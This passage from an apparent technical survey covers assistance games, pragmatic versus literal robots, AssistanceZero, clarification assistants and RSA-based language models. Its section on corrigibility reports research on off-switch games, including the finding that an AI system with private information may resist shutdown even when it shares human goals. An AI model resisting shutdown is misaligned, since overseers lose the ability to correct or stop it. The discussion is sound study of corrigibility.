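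How much an error in the human model distorts the inferred reward depends on how one measures that error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny but carefully chosen error in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also proves that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error if the likelihood is strongly log-concave, which means roughly that one reward fits the data best and the fit steadily worsens away from it. In tests with data from ten people, better human models led to better inferences, which is somewhat reassuring after the nine-observation example, where the better predictor inferred the reward less accurately.

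Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude by contrast that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that there is usually no single best reward, because many fit the same behaviour equally well. They also reject the earlier paper's measure of error, the ordinary distance between two reward functions. This distance can be large between rewards that differ only in scale, and tiny between two rewards close to zero that rank every policy in opposite orders. They base their own conclusion on how the rewards rank policies.

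For example, a Boltzmann-rational person who picks one of two actions 50.1 per cent of the time prefers that action. If the robot underestimates that frequency by 0.2 percentage points, it gets 49.9 per cent and infers the opposite preference. The mistake hardly matters if she is nearly indifferent. But the same frequencies could come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily, and then the robot would pursue the wrong goal.

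*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from the same year, argues that no realistic model of people will ever be free of error, because a complete one would require answers to many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Learning the model from data does not fully solve the problem. The paper cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a program will always face degenerate solutions if it learns the reward and the human model together from the same behaviour and favours the simplest combined explanation.

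People's mistakes are less of a problem when the robot knows about them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates pieces of code and fails to notice a security flaw in one. A system that knows what she believed about each piece can sometimes still infer from her ratings what she wants.

The recent paper *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* shows what happens when a system treats systematic mistakes as random noise. It describes language models trained on simulated human comparisons, in which three out of four labels ranked an answer that reflects a cognitive bias above the correct one.

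| Treatment of β | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the comparisons | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | 1.8% |
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better. If 75 per cent of labels favour the biased answer, the Boltzmann rule gives that answer a higher reward than the correct one, by ln(3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of this gap, but the biased answer still gets the higher reward.

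The successful method used another language model to estimate the probability that each label was biased, and lowered β for the labels it flagged as suspicious. With three biased labels for every good one, the evidence favours the correct answer once β for the biased labels is less than a third of β for the good ones. The method worked because the second model could identify which labels were likely to be biased. For four kinds of bias that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by no more than one percentage point. The biased labels were simulated, and real ones may be harder to detect.

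Most of these models assume that people's behaviour stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies someone who is still learning. A robot's users may well change too, acting literally at first and teaching more as they see what the robot picks up. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could encourage this by making robots easier to teach, and that a simpler robot may be better if people can predict what it will infer. By their ranking, a literal robot does at least as well after its user moves from H0 to H1 as it did before, and it doesn't have to detect the change.

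## When are a few levels of reasoning enough?

The simplest way to deal with the regress is to stop after a fixed number of steps. A designer picks a base model of the human, works out that many successive responses, and builds the robot that comes last. The literal robot R0 is the first response to the literal human H0, and the pragmatic robot R1 is the third. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-k player responds to a partner exactly one level below, not to a mixture of levels as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

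Milli and Dragan's ranking implies that when players share a reward and take turns playing best responses to each other, their average reward never falls. If the game has finitely many policies, that average must eventually stop rising. The designer can stop when another response would change nothing, or as soon as the pair earns as much as it would if the robot knew the goal. However, the reward may level off well below that level.

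In competitive games, further levels of reasoning may never settle on a strategy. In rock–paper–scissors, the best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again.

### Models inside models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, built truncation into a general planning method, the interactive POMDP. The agent has beliefs about the other agent, including what that agent believes, as well as about the state of the world. The computable version starts from the bottom:

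- A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else's actions as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about which level-0 agent it is dealing with.
- A level-2 agent also considers level-1 agents, and so on.

The example has two agents and two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger. An agent that opens the tiger's door loses 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two doors at random.

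An agent on its own that hears two growls from the left is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is there. A level-0 agent that allows a 20 per cent chance of someone opening a door between the growls is only 95 per cent sure. A level-1 agent also considers what the other agent knows. If the other agent started with no idea where the tiger was and has heard one growl, it is at most 85 per cent sure. Opening a door is worth the risk only for an agent that is more than 90 per cent sure, so the other agent must still be listening. The tiger therefore has not moved, and the level-1 agent can be 97 per cent sure where it is.

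This extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers M models of its partner, each of which considers M models, planning at level l means solving about M<sup>l</sup> POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each is hard to solve, and with an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

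Deeper reasoning takes less computation in CIRL because the human knows the robot's belief. Whatever the human's goal, they are reasoning about the same robot with the same belief, so the number of models doesn't multiply with each round of reasoning. With ten possible goals, each extra round adds ten planning problems for the human and one for the robot.

Other researchers have looked for versions of the general method that need less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the partner's behaviour with a simpler model in which both agents see the whole state. Prediction time grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning and the length of the plan. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples to approximate the solution.

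An agent that reasons to a finite depth cannot model a partner who reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept this limit because an agent that could model every partner would have to model partners that were modelling it, which leads to an impossibility much like the halting problem. In return, their agent always has a definite plan. An equilibrium may not provide one, because there can be several equilibria, and none specifies what to do if the partner is not following it.

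### What extra levels add

Simulations can show how much each level is worth. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had programs play four competitive games against each other. They gave each program a maximum order of reasoning:

- An order-0 program predicts its opponent from the opponent's past moves.
- An order-1 program imagines what it would do in the opponent's place.
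- An order-2 program imagines an opponent who is doing the same to it.

Each program also keeps track of which order has predicted its opponent best, and can act at any order up to its maximum.

The games were rock–paper–scissors, two five-option versions of it, and a bidding game over five rounds. Programs of orders 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents one order below them in nearly all conditions. Order 3 had only a small advantage over order 2, and order 4 had almost none over order 3. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, the order-3 program averaged more than 0.1 only against an opponent that never learned.

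This pattern persisted even with more options to choose from. De Weerd and colleagues attribute it to the order-2 opponent repeatedly changing its strategy, which makes it hard to exploit. When the order-3 program acts at order 2, the opponent can no longer predict it, loses confidence in its predictions and falls back to simpler behaviour. The order-3 program then tries to exploit that behaviour, which makes it predictable again, and the opponent recovers.

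That explanation depends on competition, where being unpredictable protects a player. Partners who share a reward benefit from being predictable. De Weerd and colleagues also studied this case, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game* (2015). They used a version of Blokpoel and colleagues' token game in which the sender has to show the receiver which square to go to, but not which way to point. After each attempt, the two programs playing the game learn only whether they succeeded.

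The table shows how many attempts failed, on average, before a pair succeeded at all 56 combinations of targets. In one setting, the sender preferred short messages. In the other, it preferred short messages that passed through the receiver's target, which is closer to what people do.

| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures, short messages | Failures, short messages through the target |
|---|---|---|---|
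| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

Two order-0 programs did worse than guessing. Suppose the sender uses a message to indicate square 3, but the receiver goes to square 6. The sender then expects the same message to lead the receiver to 6 next time, while the receiver concludes that it does not mean 6. An order-1 receiver avoids this by predicting that the sender will now use the message for square 6.

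If the sender also moves up to order 1, the misunderstanding returns and failures rise from 49 to 139. The sender now expects the receiver to avoid square 6, while the receiver expects the sender to use the message for that square. The best order for one player is one above the order its partner is actually using.

The results depend heavily on the base model, as the right-hand column shows. With an order-0 sender and an order-1 receiver, a more natural habit cut failures from 49 to 7 without any deeper reasoning. It also made second-order reasoning useful. An order-2 sender could work out which routes an order-1 receiver would find ambiguous and avoid them, so the pair never failed. Without that habit, a second level did not improve on the best shallower pair.

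### The literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the players need only one round of reasoning in a class of assistance games where the human moves first and the robot responds.

The example is a simulated building task. The human has placed one block and the robot has put another on top of it. Each has one block left to place, either at the side or on top. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

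| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward for shape 1 | Reward for shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | up | 0 | 2 |
| up | side | 0 | 2 |
| up | up | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly rational literal human who wants shape 1 always goes to the side. If she wants shape 2, either placement is fine, so she picks each half the time. Suppose the robot initially gives shape 1 a probability of 0.2. After seeing her choose the side, R0 believes in shape 1 with probability

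0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

R0 would then expect to earn 0.67 by placing its own block at the side and 1.33 by placing it on top. It therefore places the block on top, which completes shape 2. If she had started on top, R0 would have been certain that she wanted shape 2 and put its block at the side, which also completes shape 2. A human who wants shape 1 therefore cannot get it, whatever she does. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for shape 1 is below 1/3.

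Suppose an action is optimal for two goals, where the first goal has k optimal actions and the second has m. Seeing a perfectly rational literal human take that action multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by m/k. For example, the odds double if the first goal has one optimal action and the second has two. This factor is the inference ceiling, and greater rationality on her part can't raise it.

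The ceiling applies to a single step. If the human faced the same choice several times before the robot had to act, a second "side" would raise R0's belief in shape 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, and a third would raise it to 2/3. In the building task, however, the robot has to place its block after the human's first choice.

### When one round is exact

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give two conditions under which H1 and R1 do as well as any pair could:

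- Each goal has its own signal. The actions that are best for H1 under one goal are not best under any other.
- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

They call a game that meets both conditions action-separable, and they prove that in such a game, perfectly rational H1 and R1 form an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The first condition lets R1 identify the goal from the human's first action. From then on, both players know the goal and can plan as one agent. The second condition ensures that they earn the full-information reward. No pair can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing policy, and there is no need to work out H2 or R2.

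The theorem covers long games as well as short ones because all the uncertainty disappears in the first step. A common shortcut for planning in POMDPs is to assume this will happen. That usually makes the plans too optimistic, but here the assumption is correct.

The first condition requires at least as many human actions as goals. The building task would violate it if a third shape, with both blocks on top, were added. The bell example, with two signals and six dishes, also violates it, which is how the method avoids the NP-hardness result for such games. The example with red and blue buttons fails for a different reason. R0 learns nothing from either button, so H1 has no reason to prefer one.

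Milli and Dragan's lawn example passes both tests, because walking on the grass shows that it is allowed and loses no reward. The paperclip game fails the second test, because a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward when she makes one of each item. One round of reasoning still reached an equilibrium in that game, so a game that fails a test may need only one round.

The algorithm checks the conditions for the current state and belief:

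1. For each goal, find the actions that H0 might take.
2. For each human action, work out what R0 would believe and how likely it would be to make each response, assuming it is slightly noisy.
3. For each goal, calculate what each human action would earn with that robot, and keep the best actions as signals.
4. Report failure if one action is a signal for two goals, or if a signal leads to less than the full-information reward.
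5. Otherwise, return the list of signals, which R1 uses to look up the goal.

The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A<sup>H</sup>| × |A<sup>R</sup>|. With ten goals and five actions for each agent, that is 250 combinations, while the coordinator in the POMDP reduction has about 49 million choices at every step. The 250 excludes the work of calculating each action's value when the goal is known, which requires solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal. These problems are far easier than a POMDP because nothing is hidden.

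When the algorithm reports failure, the designer needs another method. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case where one action is best for several goals, so observing it narrows down the possible goals without identifying which one is correct.

### What the four pairs earn

In the building task, the algorithm finds that "side" signals shape 1 and "up" signals shape 2. R1 becomes certain of shape 1 when it sees "side", even if it initially gave that shape a probability of only 0.2. The same signals work for every initial probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the human does not need to know what the robot believes. This removes one of the difficulties with the full equilibrium, at least in this task.

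Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not report how R1 performs with a literal human, but the expected reward of all four human-robot pairs can be calculated from their payoffs, assuming one human in five wants shape 1.

| Pair | Wants shape 1 | Wants shape 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and R1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| H1 and R0 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| H0 and R0 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| H0 and R1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The value in the last row is low because a literal human who wants shape 2 puts her block at the side half the time. When she does, R1 infers that she wants shape 1 and puts its own block at the side too.

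These averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. Choosing R1 gains 0.4 with a pedagogic user and loses 0.4 with a literal one, so R1 is better only if more than half of users are pedagogic. If a fraction b of users want shape 1 and the robot knows this, the share of pedagogic users must exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b) for any b below 1/3. This threshold is 33 per cent when b is 0.25 and 89 per cent when b is 0.05. R1 is therefore hardest to justify when shape 1 is rare, although that is also when R0 most strongly favours shape 2. When b is above 1/3, both robots act the same way.

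The task is also a weak test of whether R1 benefits from understanding the signal. R1 puts its block at the side whichever action it sees, because that is right for shape 1 after "side" and for shape 2 after "up". A robot that ignored the human and always chose the side would earn the same reward in every row. The human benefits because the robot leaves the deciding block to her. The paper's test simulated this one decision between two shapes and had no human participants.

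### A signal that relies on mistakes

H1 is responding to R0, and her reason for signalling in this task disappears if R0 is perfectly reliable. R0 would then always complete shape 2. Whichever action she takes, she would earn 0 if she wants shape 1 and earn 2 if she wants shape 2, so H0 is already a best response to R0. The literal pair is an equilibrium worth 1.6, and players who choose exact best responses could stay there forever, even though a better equilibrium worth 2 exists.

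Lazarski and Fernández Fisac resolve this by having H1 expect R0 to make occasional mistakes. If she wants shape 1 and chooses the side, a mistake by R0 completes the right shape and earns 2. If she chooses the top, a mistake leaves both blocks in the wrong place and loses 2, so she prefers the side.

If she wants shape 2, any mistake ruins it, so she wants R0 to be as sure as possible. R0 is certain of shape 2 after "up" but only two-thirds sure after "side", which makes a mistake more likely, so she prefers "up". Each goal now has a different best action, so R1 can infer her goal from what she does.

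As R0 becomes more reliable, its mistakes become exponentially rarer, and the human's reason to care about them shrinks exponentially too. The table applies the paper's formulas to an initial probability of 0.2. R0 chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and a higher β makes it more reliable. The second column shows how much more a human who wants shape 2 expects to earn by choosing "up". The third shows how high her own β must be for her to choose "up" 99 per cent of the time. The last shows how sure R1 is that the human wants shape 1 after seeing "side" from a human whose β is 10.

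| β of R0 | Advantage of "up" for shape 2 | Human β needed | R1's belief in shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 69 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1,800 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.000003 | 1.4 million | 0.20 |

The advantage is also small when R0 is very noisy, because its choices then hardly depend on its beliefs. With a human β of 10, R1 builds shape 1 in only one of these five cases.

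The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a perfectly rational human, who acts on any advantage, however small. Few people would notice a difference of 0.0025 points that arises only from the mistakes of an imaginary robot. People might still choose these signals for the simpler reason that going to the side is the only sensible choice for shape 1, which leaves going up for shape 2. This could make the pairing a focal point, but no one has used the building task to test whether people find it natural.

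### Is the pragmatic robot more corrigible?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue, in reply to Milli and Dragan's case for the literal robot, that pragmatic reasoning makes a robot corrigible. They call a robot corrigible if the human can redirect it to any goal, regardless of its initial beliefs.

R1 does give people more options than R0. When the initial probability of shape 1 is low, no action leads to shape 1 with R0, while R1 has an action that leads to each shape. A literal user who wanted shape 2 and got the wrong result from R1 could learn to go up next time. A user who wants shape 1 from R0 can't learn a way to get it, at least if the robot starts each task with the same belief. But a literal user who wants shape 2 does worse with R1 than with R0 until she learns to go up.

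Corrigibility usually means that an agent permits shutdown and correction, which is how *The Oversight Game* (2025) defines it. The standard model is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act at once or let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has reason to keep the switch working when it is uncertain what the human wants and treats her decision as evidence, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, but a robot that is already certain has nothing to learn from her decision.

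R1 becomes certain after one action. In the building task, a literal human who puts her block at the side wants shape 2 two times out of three, but R1 assigns probability 1 to shape 1. R0 assigns the correct probabilities for this human and would gain from checking which shape she wants.

The building task leaves this out, because the robot cannot wait, ask or be switched off. Suppose it could ask which shape she wants before placing its block, at a price of 0.2. R1 would never ask. R0 would ask after "side", since knowing the answer would raise its expected reward from 1.33 to 1.8 after paying. A calculation with the same payoffs gives these averages:

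| | R0 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | 1.88 | 1.2 |
| H1 | 1.96 | 2.0 |

R1 is now the better choice only if more than 94 per cent of users are pedagogic, up from 50 per cent without the question. In this version, the robot that stays uncertain is easier to correct, and it loses little by being uncertain.

Uncertainty does not guarantee deference either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a more general off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, in which the human and the AI system each see things the other does not. According to *The Oversight Game*, this can lead a system to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's goals. In CIRL the human sees everything the robot sees, so this problem does not arise.

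The option to ask would also make the signal more robust. A human who wants shape 1 would earn 1.8 by going to the side and nothing by going up. A human who wants shape 2 would earn 1.8 by going to the side and 2 by going up, because going up saves the robot a question. H1 would then have a reason to signal even to a robot that never made mistakes.

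## Can a learned model replace explicit recursion?

A designer can also avoid the regress by fixing the human's policy in advance, so that the robot needs only a best response to that policy. The robot can learn this response over many simulated games instead of working through levels of reasoning while someone waits. Laidlaw and colleagues used this approach in *AssistanceZero* to train a robot for a building game with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The robot helped real people, but the simulated human it trained with did not account for the robot when planning.

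### Fixing the human's policy

Once the designer fixes the human's policy, the probability of each human action under each goal is also fixed. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP, with no need to search over human policies or choose an equilibrium. The designer can also fit the policy to recordings of real people instead of assuming that they are rational.

However, the simulated human does not adapt when the robot changes. Suppose a designer records people using the red and blue buttons with a robot that ignores them, so people press at random. In a model fitted to these recordings, a press is uninformative, so the robot's best response is to ignore the buttons. It then fetches the right object half the time, although the same people could have reached 99 per cent with a robot that responded to the buttons. Recording them again with the new robot would not help, because they would still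 have no reason to press one button over the other.

In other games, the designer could repeatedly record real people and retrain, so that people supply each human step of the recursion. Both players would then adapt, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms.

Laidlaw and colleagues define the human's policy as depending only on the state and her goal, and cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. But the 2016 result also lets her policy depend on the robot's belief, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do. If her policy ignores that belief, she cannot stop signalling her goal once the robot has understood it. The human models that worked best in *AssistanceZero* also used the history of the game.

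### A house the robot cannot see

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The human can see the goal, but the robot can't. The goal is a house from a collection that people had built. Both players receive a reward of 1 for an action that brings the building one step closer to the goal, and -1 for an action that takes it one step further away.

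Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training, most of the blocks the robot placed were wrong and lost points, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions, so the robot learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

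- a probability for each action the robot could take next;
- the total future reward;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the human could take next.

The third output is the robot's belief about the goal, which consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of 10<sup>400</sup> houses. These probabilities leave out how blocks depend on each other, but the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location. If a location has a 70 per cent chance of needing planks and a 30 per cent chance of needing to stay empty, placing planks there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

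Before acting, the robot simulates possible futures, which form a tree. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Pick the robot action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average value found so far, π is the network's probability for the action, N counts earlier visits, and c sets how much to explore.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
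3. Work out the new state and the expected reward, averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a new history, use the network's estimate of future reward there, and update the averages along the path.

The simulated human action becomes part of the history, so the goal prediction changes and the search can anticipate what the robot will learn. During training, the robot runs 100 simulations before each action. Training then moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices, and its predictions towards the true house and the human's actual actions.

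The table shows results on houses that were not used in training, with a simulated human that imitates real players.

| Team | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of house built by robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 70.8% | 200 | |
| With best PPO robot | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO robot needed changes to the training objective, including rewarding it only for its own blocks. AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search after training, so the network had already learned what planning added. The network still needed the history, because a version without memory contributed nothing.

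### Does the simulated human teach?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise the reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games. In half of those games, an experienced player who could not see the goal acted as the assistant. The last three used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to an imitation model.

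The table shows how well four of the models predicted the actions of people who had an assistant, and how much of a house each model finished when building alone. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
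| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models build much faster than people and predict them badly. Robots trained with these models also did worst when paired with the other human models. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model in the table for their main robot.

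When piKL searches for good actions, it assumes that the other player will do nothing. Like the literal human H0, it therefore never chooses an action to influence what the robot will infer, and it doesn't even plan to leave work for the robot.

Its imitation component could still have learned to teach. Its input includes the game's history and who last changed each block, so it can react to the robot and reproduce any signals that the five people gave their human assistant. But people showed little sign of behaving differently with an assistant. On the assisted games, an imitation model trained only on assisted games had a prediction error of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for one trained only on solo games. With nine games of each kind, a real difference could be hard to detect. Even if the model learned some signals, it would keep using them regardless of how the robot interpreted them.

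The robot is therefore close to the literal robot R0, and literal reasoning is enough to produce one of its most impressive behaviours. In one game, the robot built walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the robot removed the others. A literal human, who isn't trying to teach, would have broken that block anyway, because removing a wrong block earns a point. If users do teach this robot, Milli and Dragan rank the mismatch as less harmful than the reverse, in which the robot expects teaching from a literal human.

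### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two robots by imitation. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. They trained the second further on the human assistant's recorded actions, using the best of 540 training set-ups. The piKL human took 245 place and break actions when working alone, and these robots reduced that number only to 240 and 241. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house.

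Sixteen people then built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the second imitation robot, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They rated the imitation robot's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. The study did not measure whether participants taught the robot, and it did not include a robot that expected teaching, so we cannot tell how much pragmatic reasoning would narrow the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert.

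### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the human, and another would judge the outcome. Several projects built parts of this in 2026.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" and fixes the user's policy, which turns the game into a POMDP. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose a few possible goals and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. To evaluate a question, REVOIR draws a goal from this belief, simulates the user's answer, updates the belief and estimates how well it could then act. It asks the question only if that estimate, minus the burden on the user,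 exceeds the value of acting now, which is the same kind of calculation R0 made on the lawn.

On a simulated cooking task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users whose profiles it had as examples and 56 per cent for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Once users of a question-answering system could correct its answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above the lowest levels.

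REVOIR's weights measure whether a goal is consistent with what the user said, so they are more like RSA's lexicon than its speaker. A request for an omelette is consistent with wanting cheese in it, but someone who wanted cheese might have mentioned it, so the omission is some evidence against cheese. REVOIR uses that evidence only if its language model happens to account for it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different user model from the one used to test it, but they have not yet tested it with real users.

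M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained the assistant itself, a small language model (Qwen3-8B). Their task has the same structure as an assistance game, though they do not call it one. A simulated user wants an image and leaves up to 15 details out of the request. The assistant asks questions and writes a full description, and its reward is the share of missing details it recovers. Training raised that share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent when the user answered every question. The share stayed at about 14 per cent when the assistant could not ask questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

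In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant produced closer matches to a reference image, asked fewer questions and took less time. This is good evidence that training against a fixed simulated user can carry over to people. But making the simulated user more realistic did not clearly help. When tested with users who might lose patience, an assistant trained with such users recovered 65.9 per cent of details, while one trained with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent.

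Other researchers are trying to simulate users in more detail. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) proposes simulators that model how users evaluate an assistant as well as what they say. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) generates conversations with a user whose beliefs and goals change. One assistant sees these changes and writes the replies, and a second learns from those replies without seeing the changes.

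### Putting RSA into a network

Language researchers had already tried replacing recursion with learning. In 2021, Hu and colleagues used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours. They first trained a network on single colours and their descriptions, which gave it a lexicon but no examples of how people adapt their words to the alternatives. They then adjusted speaker and listener networks in small steps to maximise G, the quantity that RSA's recursion never lowers.

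The literal listener picked the right colour 83.4 per cent of the time. One round of ordinary RSA reached 87.3 per cent, the new method 87.4 per cent, and a model trained on people's descriptions in context 85.7 per cent. But the speaker and listener networks started afresh for every set of three colours and took nine steps each time, so the new method changed the computation but still did it at run time. Moving it out of run time would require amortised inference, in which a network keeps what it has learned and applies it to new colours in a single pass.

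The pragmatic speakers also matched people's word choices less well than the literal speaker did. In one example, ordinary RSA called a grey square "blue", which distinguished it from the other two colours, but a person had described it differently.

RSA's other practical problem is that someone has to list the possible words and meanings. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models to generate them. Its framework has "proposers" that suggest alternatives, "evaluators" that judge them, and "selectors" that apply explicit rules.

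One of their models describes a target so that a listener can tell it apart from other objects. It proposes descriptions, checks which objects each one fits, and scores each description by the fraction of the other objects it rules out. If no description rules out all of them, the model adds detail to the best ones and tries again, up to five times. For the face with glasses and a mustache, "glasses" rules out one of the other two faces and scores 1/2. Adding "and a mustache" rules out both and scores 1.

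In three case studies, the proposers reliably generated useful alternatives. The evaluators were good at intuitive judgements but less good at theoretical ones. This approach removes the hand-written list, but the reasoning steps are still explicit.

### How well do language models infer what people mean?

Language models might have learned pragmatic inference from text without anyone building in recursion. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) tested this with a party game. A speaker sees a target on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a clue to help listeners guess it. For a target of 70, one person wrote "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average.

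The largest models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, came close to human accuracy as listeners. Even without written reasoning, the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Adding an explicit round of RSA did not make the guesses significantly more accurate, perhaps because the models already made such inferences or were too confident for RSA to change much.

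RSA did help them give clues. In this version, Qwen3 32B generated 32 possible clues and favoured those that would lead a simulated listener to guess the target. The table shows the average distance between the guess and the target.

| Source of clue | Qwen3 32B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct answer | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3, direct answer with RSA | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | 12.3 | 14.2 |
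| Qwen3, written reasoning with RSA | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 9.0 |

RSA made the model's clues better than people's when Qwen3 was guessing, but they were still worse than people's when people were guessing. RSA's recursion had chosen clues for a listener much like Qwen3, so part of the gain came from conventions that people did not share.

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to make the comparison central to RSA, which is to ask what the speaker would have said if she had meant something else. A model writes its own practice questions and answers them with instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. It then trains on its good answers with the instructions removed, followed by reinforcement learning in which it judges its own answers. As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the procedure with general instructions to think about the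 implied meaning instead.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly. PragMega covers several kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig tests understanding of whether an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA tests understanding of what an expression stands for.

| Test | Before training | General instructions | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
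| PragMega | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Training brought the model to about human level, but the control accounts for 3.0 of the 5.5 points gained on average, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on teaching the comparison. On PragMega and Ludwig, the extra gain from comparing alternatives is about the size of the sampling error. The kinds of mistakes that became rarer are stronger evidence. On PragMega, answers that took words too literally fell from 30 to 15 and those that missed the speaker's intent fell from 40 to 22, while unsupported inferences did not decrease. The method also improved Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

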